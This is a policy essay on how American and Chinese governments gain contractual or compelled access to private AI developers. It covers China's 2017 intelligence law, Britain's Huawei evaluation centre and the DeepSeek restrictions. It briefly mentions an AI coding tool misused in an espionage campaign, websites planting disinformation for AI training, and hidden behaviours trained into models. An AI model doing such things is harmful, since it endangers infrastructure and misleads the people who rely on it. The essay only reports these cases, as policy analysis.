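# Contract and compulsion: how governments gain access to AI firms, and what rival states can believe

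## Why rival governments need to know what private AI developers are doing

Private companies build the most capable AI systems in both the United States and China. Each government worries about what the other country's companies might build or lose control of, and the two have been preparing to discuss this since Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. But if Beijing asks whether an American company has a dangerous model, or Washington asks whether a Chinese company has had a serious accident, the officials who receive the question may well not know. They would have to get the answer from a firm their government does not own, and then persuade a rival government to accept it.

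The dispute over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is one example. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had built the model and warned of its dangers, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. By August, officials in Beijing privately feared that someone could turn it into a cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted to know why Anthropic barred China from even ordinary uses, according to Bloomberg sources cited in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in an official journal that Mythos and a second American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, posed a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber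 threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that Chen gave no example of an attack.

Two weeks before Chen's article, a social media account with ties to the Chinese state broadcaster had made the talks conditional on the United States first proving that the same safety, disclosure and audit rules bind its AI companies. Chinese officials often use the account to signal policy, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington, in turn, complains that Chinese companies train their models on American ones. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions over such theft after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a strong new system. On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents, and spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency",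 according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The two governments agreed that month to set up such a channel, but by mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The companies and the state bodies

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, lists five leading American ones: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Tencent (Hunyuan), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance and Zhipu AI.

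In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with the developers. Commerce also runs export controls, the National Security Agency has the deepest cyber expertise, and the Treasury, under Bessent, leads the talks with China. In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) regulates AI services, the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence, and the Foreign Ministry speaks for the government abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI.

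None of these bodies can do the whole job. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), from the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test a frontier model and the people who can give orders to the company that made it are mostly different.

### Reassurance and confidence-building measures

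Reassurance means the steps a state takes to convince a rival that it is not doing, or hiding, something the rival fears. These steps include confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as notification or a hotline, that lower the risk of misjudgment. Unlike arms control, they do not limit arms or technology. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, distinguish the two by intent: confidence-building measures work through transparency and cooperation, arms control through agreed limits and reductions.

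Many people on both sides would start with confidence-building measures because they require less. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that technical experts from the two governments should exchange information regularly for some time before anyone raises red lines or restrictions on releasing models. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggest beginning with measures against AI-enabled cyber incidents. The companies have taken part in this discussion for years. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on the subject.

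Cold War agreements covered weapons that states owned, an advantage that these proposals lack. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts therefore developed a radiation detector that told the two apart by their neutron signatures, so that inspectors could check a missile without much disturbing its base. This was arms control, which went further than a confidence-building measure, but both kinds of arrangement could rely on the same conditions. The Soviet state knew where its missiles were and could order an officer to let the inspectors in, and the detector gave the Americans a reading that did not depend on Moscow's honesty.

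Governments start from a much weaker position with AI than they did with nuclear weapons. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies have led modern AI, and Egan and colleagues report that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of American AI computing capacity. They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". There is also no AI equivalent of the neutron detector yet. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for looking inside a neural network are not yet mature enough for experts to generally accept the results as conclusive.

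### Finding out, making the firm act, and being believed

A government's assurances about a company are of little use to a rival unless the government can find out what the company is doing and make it act on the promises the government has given, and the rival believes the government's reports.

Belfield (2024) observed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Belfield sorted the remedies into four duties on companies: to give notice before a very large training run, to describe their security, to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. In the United States, such duties rested on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January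 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without such information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that in October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still proposing a requirement that companies disclose how far they use AI to build new models.

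AI companies are often the first to learn of a threat. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists an espionage campaign, detected and disrupted by Anthropic, in which a Chinese-linked group used the company's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. But outsiders can also find threats without data from the AI companies' systems. The paper also lists a network of more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence that planted disinformation for AI systems to learn from, which intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors traced without such data. Sometimes neither companies nor governments can assess a threat alone. Since April 2024, American nuclear-security officials have tested Anthropic's models for proliferation risk in a Top Secret setting, because judging the danger takes knowledge that a private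 company does not have.

Officials who cannot find out what private AI developers are doing may unknowingly give a rival government false information. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that no incident has happened, because no company has reported one. If Beijing later learned that one had, it would have trouble telling whether Washington had lied or had not known. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* similarly warns that poor domestic visibility on either side could lead to confusion or misperception between the two governments.

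A government needs to be able to make a firm act because most useful assurances concern what the firm will do in the future, such as keeping a model from the public or guarding it against theft. Companies have already been slow to keep voluntary promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on the capabilities of its systems and on outside involvement in testing them. According to Egan and colleagues, when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it published a brief document three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after launch. Such a delay is a minor embarrassment for a company, but if the US government had promised a rival that the evaluation would be ready at launch, the delay would have broken a promise between states. China has a similar problem within its government. Its Foreign Ministry can negotiate, but according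 to Asia Society it lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage the AI industry.

A government only partly controls whether a rival believes it. Meeting this condition can also conflict with meeting the other two. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model itself, but Asia Society's analysts note that people in Washington easily hear this as a bid for American technology. They also note that close cooperation between American agencies and American developers strengthens a belief in Beijing that the developers are becoming part of the national-security state. So the cooperation that lets Washington learn about a company may also give Beijing a reason to distrust what Washington reports about it.

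### From voluntary pledge to secret order

Governments gain access to companies in two broad ways. Contractual access covers information or systems that a firm gives its government under a contract or voluntary agreement it was free to decline. Compelled access covers information, systems or help that a firm must give under a law that penalizes refusal. Real arrangements fall along a range between these two, and a good way to place one is to ask what the company would lose by refusing.

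A voluntary pledge is the easiest commitment for a developer to make. The five leading American developers first published their frameworks for managing their models' risks as pledges that no law obliged them to keep. China Daily reports that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance.

Under a testing agreement, a developer goes further and lets outsiders use its model. CAISI has such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, but again does not require it.

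Under a procurement contract, the government also pays the company. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded leading AI companies contracts of $200 million. A company can turn such a contract down, but once it signs, it must provide whatever access the contract specifies.

Licence conditions fall somewhere between contract and compulsion, and it is not obvious which they should count as. The government controls a permission the company needs, and the company can refuse the terms only by giving up the activity. American export licences work this way. So does the CAC's filing system, which requires security assessments from developers of foundational language models and serves as the main clearance for generative AI services in China.

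Statutory reporting duties are a form of compulsion. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). New York's RAISE Act allows about 72 hours for notification, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. China introduced such duties earlier. Its August 2023 rules require providers that detect illegal content or misuse to promptly stop generating the content, fix the problem and inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). California's reports go to the state's emergency services, which matters for diplomacy because Beijing would direct its questions to Washington.

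Secret orders, which a company must obey and may not discuss, are at the far end. A British technical capability notice, for example, requires a communications company to keep the technical means to comply with surveillance warrants. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, is also near this end.

Both systems therefore combine voluntary and compulsory instruments. Voluntary measures can also become compulsory. Since January 2026 SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow their own published risk frameworks, which began as pledges, or face civil penalties. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Others in the American debate fear that even a voluntary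 review before release will turn into licensing. And a company that depends on a government for export permissions and defence contracts may not feel very free to decline a "voluntary" test.

### Seeing, stopping and silencing

The scale measures how hard a government can press a firm, but not which powers it can press for. Three of these powers are easy to confuse: the power to see inside a firm, the power to stop it from doing something, and the power to silence it.

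CAISI can see a good deal of what AI companies are doing, but it cannot stop them, since it issues no licences and does not control releases. Other parts of the US government can. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 model over national-security risks, then two weeks later allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to have it, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). In China, the CAC can hold back a service by withholding clearance, and *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. Yet Asia Society's analysts find that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to judge frontier risks, so a Chinese regulator may be able to halt a model without being able to assess how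 dangerous it is.

Silencing works through secrecy duties, which are legal or contractual bans on a firm revealing what it gave the state or what the state told it to do. Seeing helps a government find out what a firm is doing, and stopping helps it keep a promise. Silencing mostly makes the government harder to believe, because a rival that knows the power exists can no longer be much reassured by a company's denial or silence. There can still be good reasons for secrecy. The June 2026 executive order provides for a classified test of models' cyber abilities, since publishing the thresholds could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defence. As a result, American officials could tell Beijing that a model had passed but could not show what the test required.

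## China's 2017 National Intelligence Law and the Huawei dispute

Foreign officials often cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) when they explain why they distrust a Chinese company. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Debate over its meaning has centred on Huawei, the world's largest maker of equipment for 5G mobile networks. By 2017 Huawei had spent years letting security-cleared engineers in Britain examine its products, so its case is a rare test of whether a company can make up for its government's powers by being open.

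### What the law requires

Critics of the law quote Article 7, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they know of that work. A company can therefore be compelled to give an agency access and forbidden to tell its customers.

Article 8, the main safeguard, requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 31 makes them punishable if they do.

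Article 14 adds to the general duty a power for intelligence agencies, when working lawfully, to call on state bodies, organisations and citizens for the help they need. China Justice Observer, a legal information site, translates the verb for "call on" as "require", and Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates it as "demand". Article 5 lists the agencies as the state security organs, the intelligence arms of the police, and military intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration and the Foreign Ministry would handle many questions about an AI company, but they are not on the list, so neither can use Article 14 to obtain answers from a developer.

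The law also lets intelligence officers, with the right approvals and papers, enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take files (Article 16). They may set up their own work sites and equipment, and may requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, provided they return them and pay for any loss (Article 17). Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing and internal security, points out that earlier laws, above all the Counterespionage Law of 2014, already allowed most of this. The broad duty to help with intelligence work was newer.

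Articles 28 and 29 set out the penalties. Anyone who obstructs an agency's lawful work faces discipline by their employer, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries the same penalties. The law sets no fine for companies, so the direct risk is to a firm's managers and staff rather than its finances.

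### What the text leaves open

The law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work". Article 2 ties both to President Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which covers economic and social development as well as sovereignty and territory. Tanner contrasts this with the American executive order on intelligence activities, which at least defines its terms and lists prohibitions.

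No article of the National Intelligence Law gives a person or company the right to refuse. The penalties apply to obstruction, and the law does not specify whether declining to help counts, so a company might argue that it does not. But under rules that the Chinese government issued in November 2017 for the Counterespionage Law, refusing help that the law requires shows an intention to obstruct, according to The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. Those rules apply only to counter-espionage, but relying on that limit would be risky for a firm because state security officers enforce both laws. The revised *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's translation, specifically names telecoms and internet companies among those that must assist an investigation.

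Article 27 lets any individual or organisation report an agency that breaks the law, and obliges the authorities that receive the report to investigate and reply. Tanner notes that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. The law contains no procedure for suing or for suspending an improper demand while someone examines it.

The law's reach abroad is the hardest of these questions. Article 10 lets the agencies work both inside and outside China, and Article 7 covers "any organisation", but no article settles whether a subsidiary registered in London, or an engineer working there, has to obey. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, told the American telecoms regulator in a filing that the law binds Chinese firms wherever they are. The text does not say this explicitly, though it contains no exemption for work overseas either.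 In practice the gap may offer little protection, because the parent company in Shenzhen is plainly an organisation in China and can instruct its subsidiaries.

### The argument over its meaning

Tanner argued within weeks of the law's passage that its drafters were shifting citizens' duties from "defense" to "offense". The Counterespionage Law had required Chinese organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the new law required them to help China's agencies gather intelligence. Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, took the opposite view, writing that "national intelligence work must be defensive in nature" (quoted in The Diplomat, 2019).

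The text gives Gu's argument some support, but the wording favours Tanner's. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect intelligence on foreign organisations that endanger China's security and on Chinese people who collude with them, which is defensive work. But Article 2 lists informing major national decisions as the first purpose of intelligence, and none of the 32 articles confines the agencies to defence. An officer who wanted a foreign chip maker's plans could justify the request as support for economic policy. Even if Gu were right, a foreign customer could not tell whether a particular request was defensive.

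Huawei defended itself in more detail. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun and filed it with the US Federal Communications Commission in May 2018. The commission was then considering a rule against subsidising purchases from suppliers it judged a security risk. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about four of the opinion's claims.

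The first argument was that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, a hidden route into a network. This is literally correct, since the law never uses the word. But the law states no limit on "assistance", and Article 17 lets officers install equipment on premises they have requisitioned. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate.

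The second claim was that Chinese law protects a company's legitimate interests. Article 8 includes this protection, but it is unclear who would enforce it. A partner at a Chinese firm, who asked Yang for anonymity, could think of no case in which a company had refused, and concluded that "China does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of published precedents is normal. That is a fair point, but the safeguard is still untested.

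Zhong Lun also claimed that Huawei's overseas subsidiaries and staff fall outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, called this a "red herring" because a company that refused the state would suffer for it regardless of the statute. Zhong Lun's weakest claim is its last, that the scope of counter-terrorism and counter-espionage work is explicit. Yang reports that Chinese authorities have stretched the meaning of national security to cover investigating charity workers and Chinese staff at foreign news organisations.

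Huawei then used the opinion across Europe, with a review by the London firm Clifford Chance attached. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be treated as a legal opinion on Chinese law, and that one of the two Zhong Lun lawyers, Chen Jihong, held the title of "outstanding lawyer Party member". Chen's Party membership does not make the reasoning wrong. Foreign regulators could still learn little from the opinion, mainly because Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the Party risk disbarment or prison, so Huawei could hardly have obtained a public opinion with the opposite conclusion from a Beijing firm.

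Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a critique of the declaration in March 2019. According to the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, Clarke objected that the declaration deals with the central government and leaves out what provincial and local governments might demand. His more basic objection was that law does not constrain the Chinese government. By Clarke's account, another American scholar, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei's position.

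Clarke's second objection depends on how Chinese courts and agencies behave. *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concludes that the Party uses the courts to advance its policies. The commission has long criticized Beijing, but Williams's more even-tempered *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (2020) also finds that the judiciary is not independent in cases involving national security. Williams finds it hard to imagine a Chinese company openly defying the security services as Apple defied the FBI by refusing to help unlock an iPhone.

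Williams also thinks American politicians overstate the Party's control. Chinese companies have resisted some official requests for data outside national security cases, and the government does not have live access to everything companies hold. But Williams quotes Samm Sacks as saying, "If the Chinese government wants something, they can get it." That is a weaker claim than constant control, but still a serious one for a foreign customer.

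Critics of Huawei cite Article 7 as proof of a duty to cooperate, yet many of them also hold that Chinese law matters little because the Party stands above it. Sinopsis reasonably argues that refusing the security services was already very hard before 2017, and that the law put an existing practice in writing. This gave foreign officials something they could quote in public without revealing classified material or explaining how the Party works.

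The Chinese government has denied that the law threatens foreign customers. In March 2019 Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, but added that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. The statute contains no such instruction to the intelligence agencies, and the Foreign Ministry does not direct them, so Zhang could describe a policy but could not guarantee it. Beijing also replies that American surveillance law reaches into companies too. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) likewise describes the Chinese law as partly an attempt to catch up with arrangements that other countries built decades ago.

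### Britain's evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and the government sponsored their clearances. Huawei agreed to this contractual access because it wanted to supply critical national networks.

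Few companies have shown a foreign government as much as Huawei showed Britain. From 2014 an oversight board checked the centre's work. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the audits for 2018 and 2019 raised no major concerns. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building for holding all of the company's source code. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had 39 staff by the end of 2019, and that year they evaluated 42 products and analysed four of the networks in which British operators used them.

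At first the results favoured Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government's National Security Adviser that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board's *2017 Annual Report* could offer "only limited assurance" for 2017–18. In March 2019 the board found further significant problems in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the old ones. Its report on 2019, published in September 2020, found limited progress, but the board still had no confidence that Huawei could complete the overhaul it had promised.

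The board's complaint was about quality. The law firm Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the British authorities did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Some of the centre's work in 2019 dealt with binary equivalence, which means checking that the program running in the equipment comes from the source code the inspectors read. Without that check, reading the code proves little about the product. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to rule out, because an attacker from any country can exploit an ordinary flaw, and a deliberate flaw may look like a mistake.

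Huawei's openness gave British officials detailed evidence that its software was worse than they had thought, and they lowered their assurance accordingly. Even a perfect result from the engineers at Banbury would not have resolved the concern about Huawei's legal duty. The engineers could examine only code that Huawei had already written, and they aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years. Article 14 concerns orders that an agency might give after an evaluation, and 5G networks run largely on software that a supplier can change with an update.

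### Australia's reason and Britain's reason

Australia excluded Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE, from its 5G networks in August 2018. The government did not name either company but referred to suppliers likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", and argued that using them could leave an operator unable to protect its network. Huawei answered that Chinese law does not authorize Beijing to compel backdoors and that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work.

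The reply did not address Australia's stated worry, which was that an order might be "extrajudicial", meaning outside the legal process. An opinion on what Chinese statutes permit could not rule out such an order. The Strategist, published by an Australian security think tank, defends the decision by arguing that the government did not need to prove Huawei guilty of anything, only to judge whether relying on the company was prudent.

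There was little public proof that Huawei had spied for China. The Strategist's strongest example is the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei supplied most of the computing infrastructure and *Le Monde* reported five years of data theft. That shows at least poor security, but not that Huawei took part. The Internet Governance Project's *Let's have an honest conversation about Huawei* (2019) argues that none of the known Chinese cyber-espionage cases of the previous decade had relied on the victim's use of Huawei products. Hawes (2022), in *Huawei*, likewise calls the spying claims vague and poorly substantiated, yet accepts that keeping the company out of 5G may be prudent. These two positions are compatible, because a government choosing equipment that will stay in place for many years has reason to care about what the supplier might later have to do, even if the supplier's record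 is clean.

British officials weighed the same risk but at first thought they could manage it by limiting where Huawei's equipment was used. In January 2020 the government kept Huawei out of the sensitive core of 5G networks but let operators use its equipment for up to 35 percent of the rest. The NCSC's published reasons for treating Huawei as a "high risk vendor" included Chinese cyber attacks on Britain, the low quality of Huawei's engineering, and the possibility that Beijing could use the 2017 law to order the company to harm Britain.

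American sanctions upset this compromise. The US Commerce Department had put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its export blacklist in May 2019, but Huawei could still buy chips from foreign factories that used American tools. In May 2020, as Williams recounts, the department barred companies anywhere in the world from using American machinery or software to design or make chips for Huawei. Huawei would have to rebuild its products around other components, and the NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the security of future Huawei equipment. On 14 July the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they already had by 2027.

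Australia acted because of the Chinese government's power over Huawei, while Britain's stated reason for its final ban was the American government's power over Huawei's suppliers. Washington had also been pressing its allies to exclude the company, so the sanctions may have given British ministers a convenient technical ground for a decision they had other motives to take. But the timing suggests that Britain would have kept its January policy for longer without the American export rule of May 2020. The evaluation centre had built up its knowledge over ten years, and the rule made much of that knowledge a poor guide to what Huawei would sell next.

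### Later evidence, from TikTok to DeepSeek

*China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* predicted in August 2017 that the law would fuel fears of Chinese firms abroad. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that this had happened. Its examples include the Australian ban, a similar Swedish ban in 2020, India's ban on TikTok the same year, and Switzerland's 2023 closure of a Chinese-owned hotel beside an airbase.

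These cases show distrust, but they do not clearly show that the law caused it. India banned TikTok weeks after a deadly clash on its border with China, and a hotel next to military aircraft would worry most governments under any law. The article itself concedes that China's record of spying was cause enough. The distrust is also older than the law. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee concluded that Huawei and ZTE would have to obey a Chinese government request to misuse their systems. The law seems to have made the suspicion easier to state and harder to rebut. Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with countries that had excluded it, but if a Chinese agency made a lawful demand, the company would have to break either the agreement or Article 7.

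American officials apply the same reasoning to individuals. A bulletin from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, warns American companies that Chinese laws may compel their locally employed Chinese staff to help with intelligence work. Such a warning casts suspicion on people who have done nothing wrong and have no way to prove it.

Governments soon applied the same argument to AI after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China. Australia banned its products from federal government systems in February. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful. She argued that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies and that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was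 safe from them. In July, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration after its cyber security agency warned that the company has to cooperate with Chinese state bodies. Other restrictions had different grounds. Italy's regulator blocked the app in January because DeepSeek had not adequately explained how it handled personal data, an objection regulators also raise against American companies.

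None of these governments needed evidence that DeepSeek had handed anything over. Kamp put the burden of proof on the company, and Williams had already explained in 2020 that a Chinese firm cannot meet that burden, because even one that wants to be independent of the state has no credible way to show that it is.

The argument is stronger against services that send data to China than against models that users run themselves. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a hospital or ministry abroad can run one on its own computers without sending the company anything. DeepSeek would then have none of the user's data to hand over under Article 14. An agency might still have had something hidden in the model during training, and current tests could miss it. In 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a comparable offer to license the company's 5G technology to a buyer who could operate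 it completely independently of Huawei. Nobody in the United States accepted. A Chinese AI developer that instead copied the Banbury centre by letting foreign officials inspect its unreleased models would first have to deal with Chinese laws that restrict what companies may disclose abroad.

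## Military-civil fusion and what it says about Chinese AI firms

Foreign governments worry about what a Chinese agency might one day order a company to do under the intelligence law. Military-civil fusion, China's national policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement, raises the more immediate worry that a company may already be working for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) because the work pays. Foreign governments therefore find it hard to believe that any Chinese AI developer is purely civilian.

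### Origins and instruments

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the defence and civilian economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), dates the present policy to 2007, under President Hu Jintao. Unlike Deng, Xi Jinping has emphasised bringing civilian technology into the PLA and having private companies compete for work that state-owned arms makers had long kept to themselves. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Communist Party's Politburo created a commission, headed by Xi, to make ministries, provinces and the armed forces carry it out.

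The PLA advertises contracts on a procurement website, so a company without military contacts can find them and bid. Central and local governments run investment funds for firms whose products have both civilian and military uses. Companies and defence institutes also share laboratories. In 2018 Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, set up a laboratory for command-and-control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Officials have been aligning military and civilian technical standards so that one component can meet both. The PLA also recruits civilian specialists.

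Military-civil fusion depends almost entirely on money rather than orders. Companies take part by bidding for contracts, applying for subsidies or moving into special industrial zones, and they can decline to do any of these. According to McFaul and colleagues, many take part because military contracts can carry higher margins than civilian sales, a successful public contract can lead to others that the PLA offers by invitation only, and registered suppliers get subsidies and some prestige. China also has mobilisation laws that let the state requisition civilian resources, but these powers are for emergencies.

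Analysts disagree about whether the policy has worked. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, and Lorand Laskai argued in Defense One (2021) that the first Trump administration's often hyperbolic messaging had created myths about it. They thought the underlying concern was legitimate, since Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. But they objected that the administration had tried to ban TikTok partly as an "active" participant in military-civil fusion, with scant evidence of harm to national security. A commentary in The Strategy Bridge (2019) likewise urged readers to notice the policy's inefficiencies and weaknesses as well as its momentum. Kania (2023) nonetheless told a congressional commission, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, that the policy was a consequential part of Beijing's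 strategy to overtake the United States, and named AI among the fields where it might matter most.

### How far AI companies take part

When Kania and Laskai wrote, the argument rested largely on policy documents and individual cases. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so the collection includes drones and logistics systems as well as language models. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, the researchers looked up the 338 organisations that had won two or more and sorted them by type.

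| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | not given here | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The contract values are incomplete, because more than a fifth of the notices for companies and over a third of those for research institutions gave no value, but the pattern is fairly clear. Of the 338 repeat suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won more contracts than either of the other groups but received only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts. The only company reporting no state ownership to win at least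 20 was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

These results support part of each side's case. Kania and Laskai's caution still holds for the large contracts, which go mostly to the old arms makers. But private companies that bid won 61 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for state-owned ones, which suggests that the barriers to private companies have fallen. Each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, so the true success rates are lower. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused any of this. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, is more confident that the policy has sped up the PLA's modernisation.

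The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, against a Chinese military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Classified contracts are missing, so the real total is almost certainly higher. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines the PLA's published requests for proposals from the same two years, which cover decision support, sensors and data fusion, among many other things.

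Later evidence comes from Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, which reports that private companies lead state-owned ones in winning PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and that military institutions were already piloting some uses. These sellers need not have any relationship with DeepSeek, since they can build on its published weights. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with military links had built on Meta's Llama model in the same way, and few people would call Meta a PLA supplier for that reason.

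### From a policy to a blacklist

American officials have often described military-civil fusion as if it were compulsory. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told an audience in San Francisco that Chinese law obliged companies and researchers to share technology with the military. If that were true, every Chinese AI company would be a potential military supplier, however it described its business.

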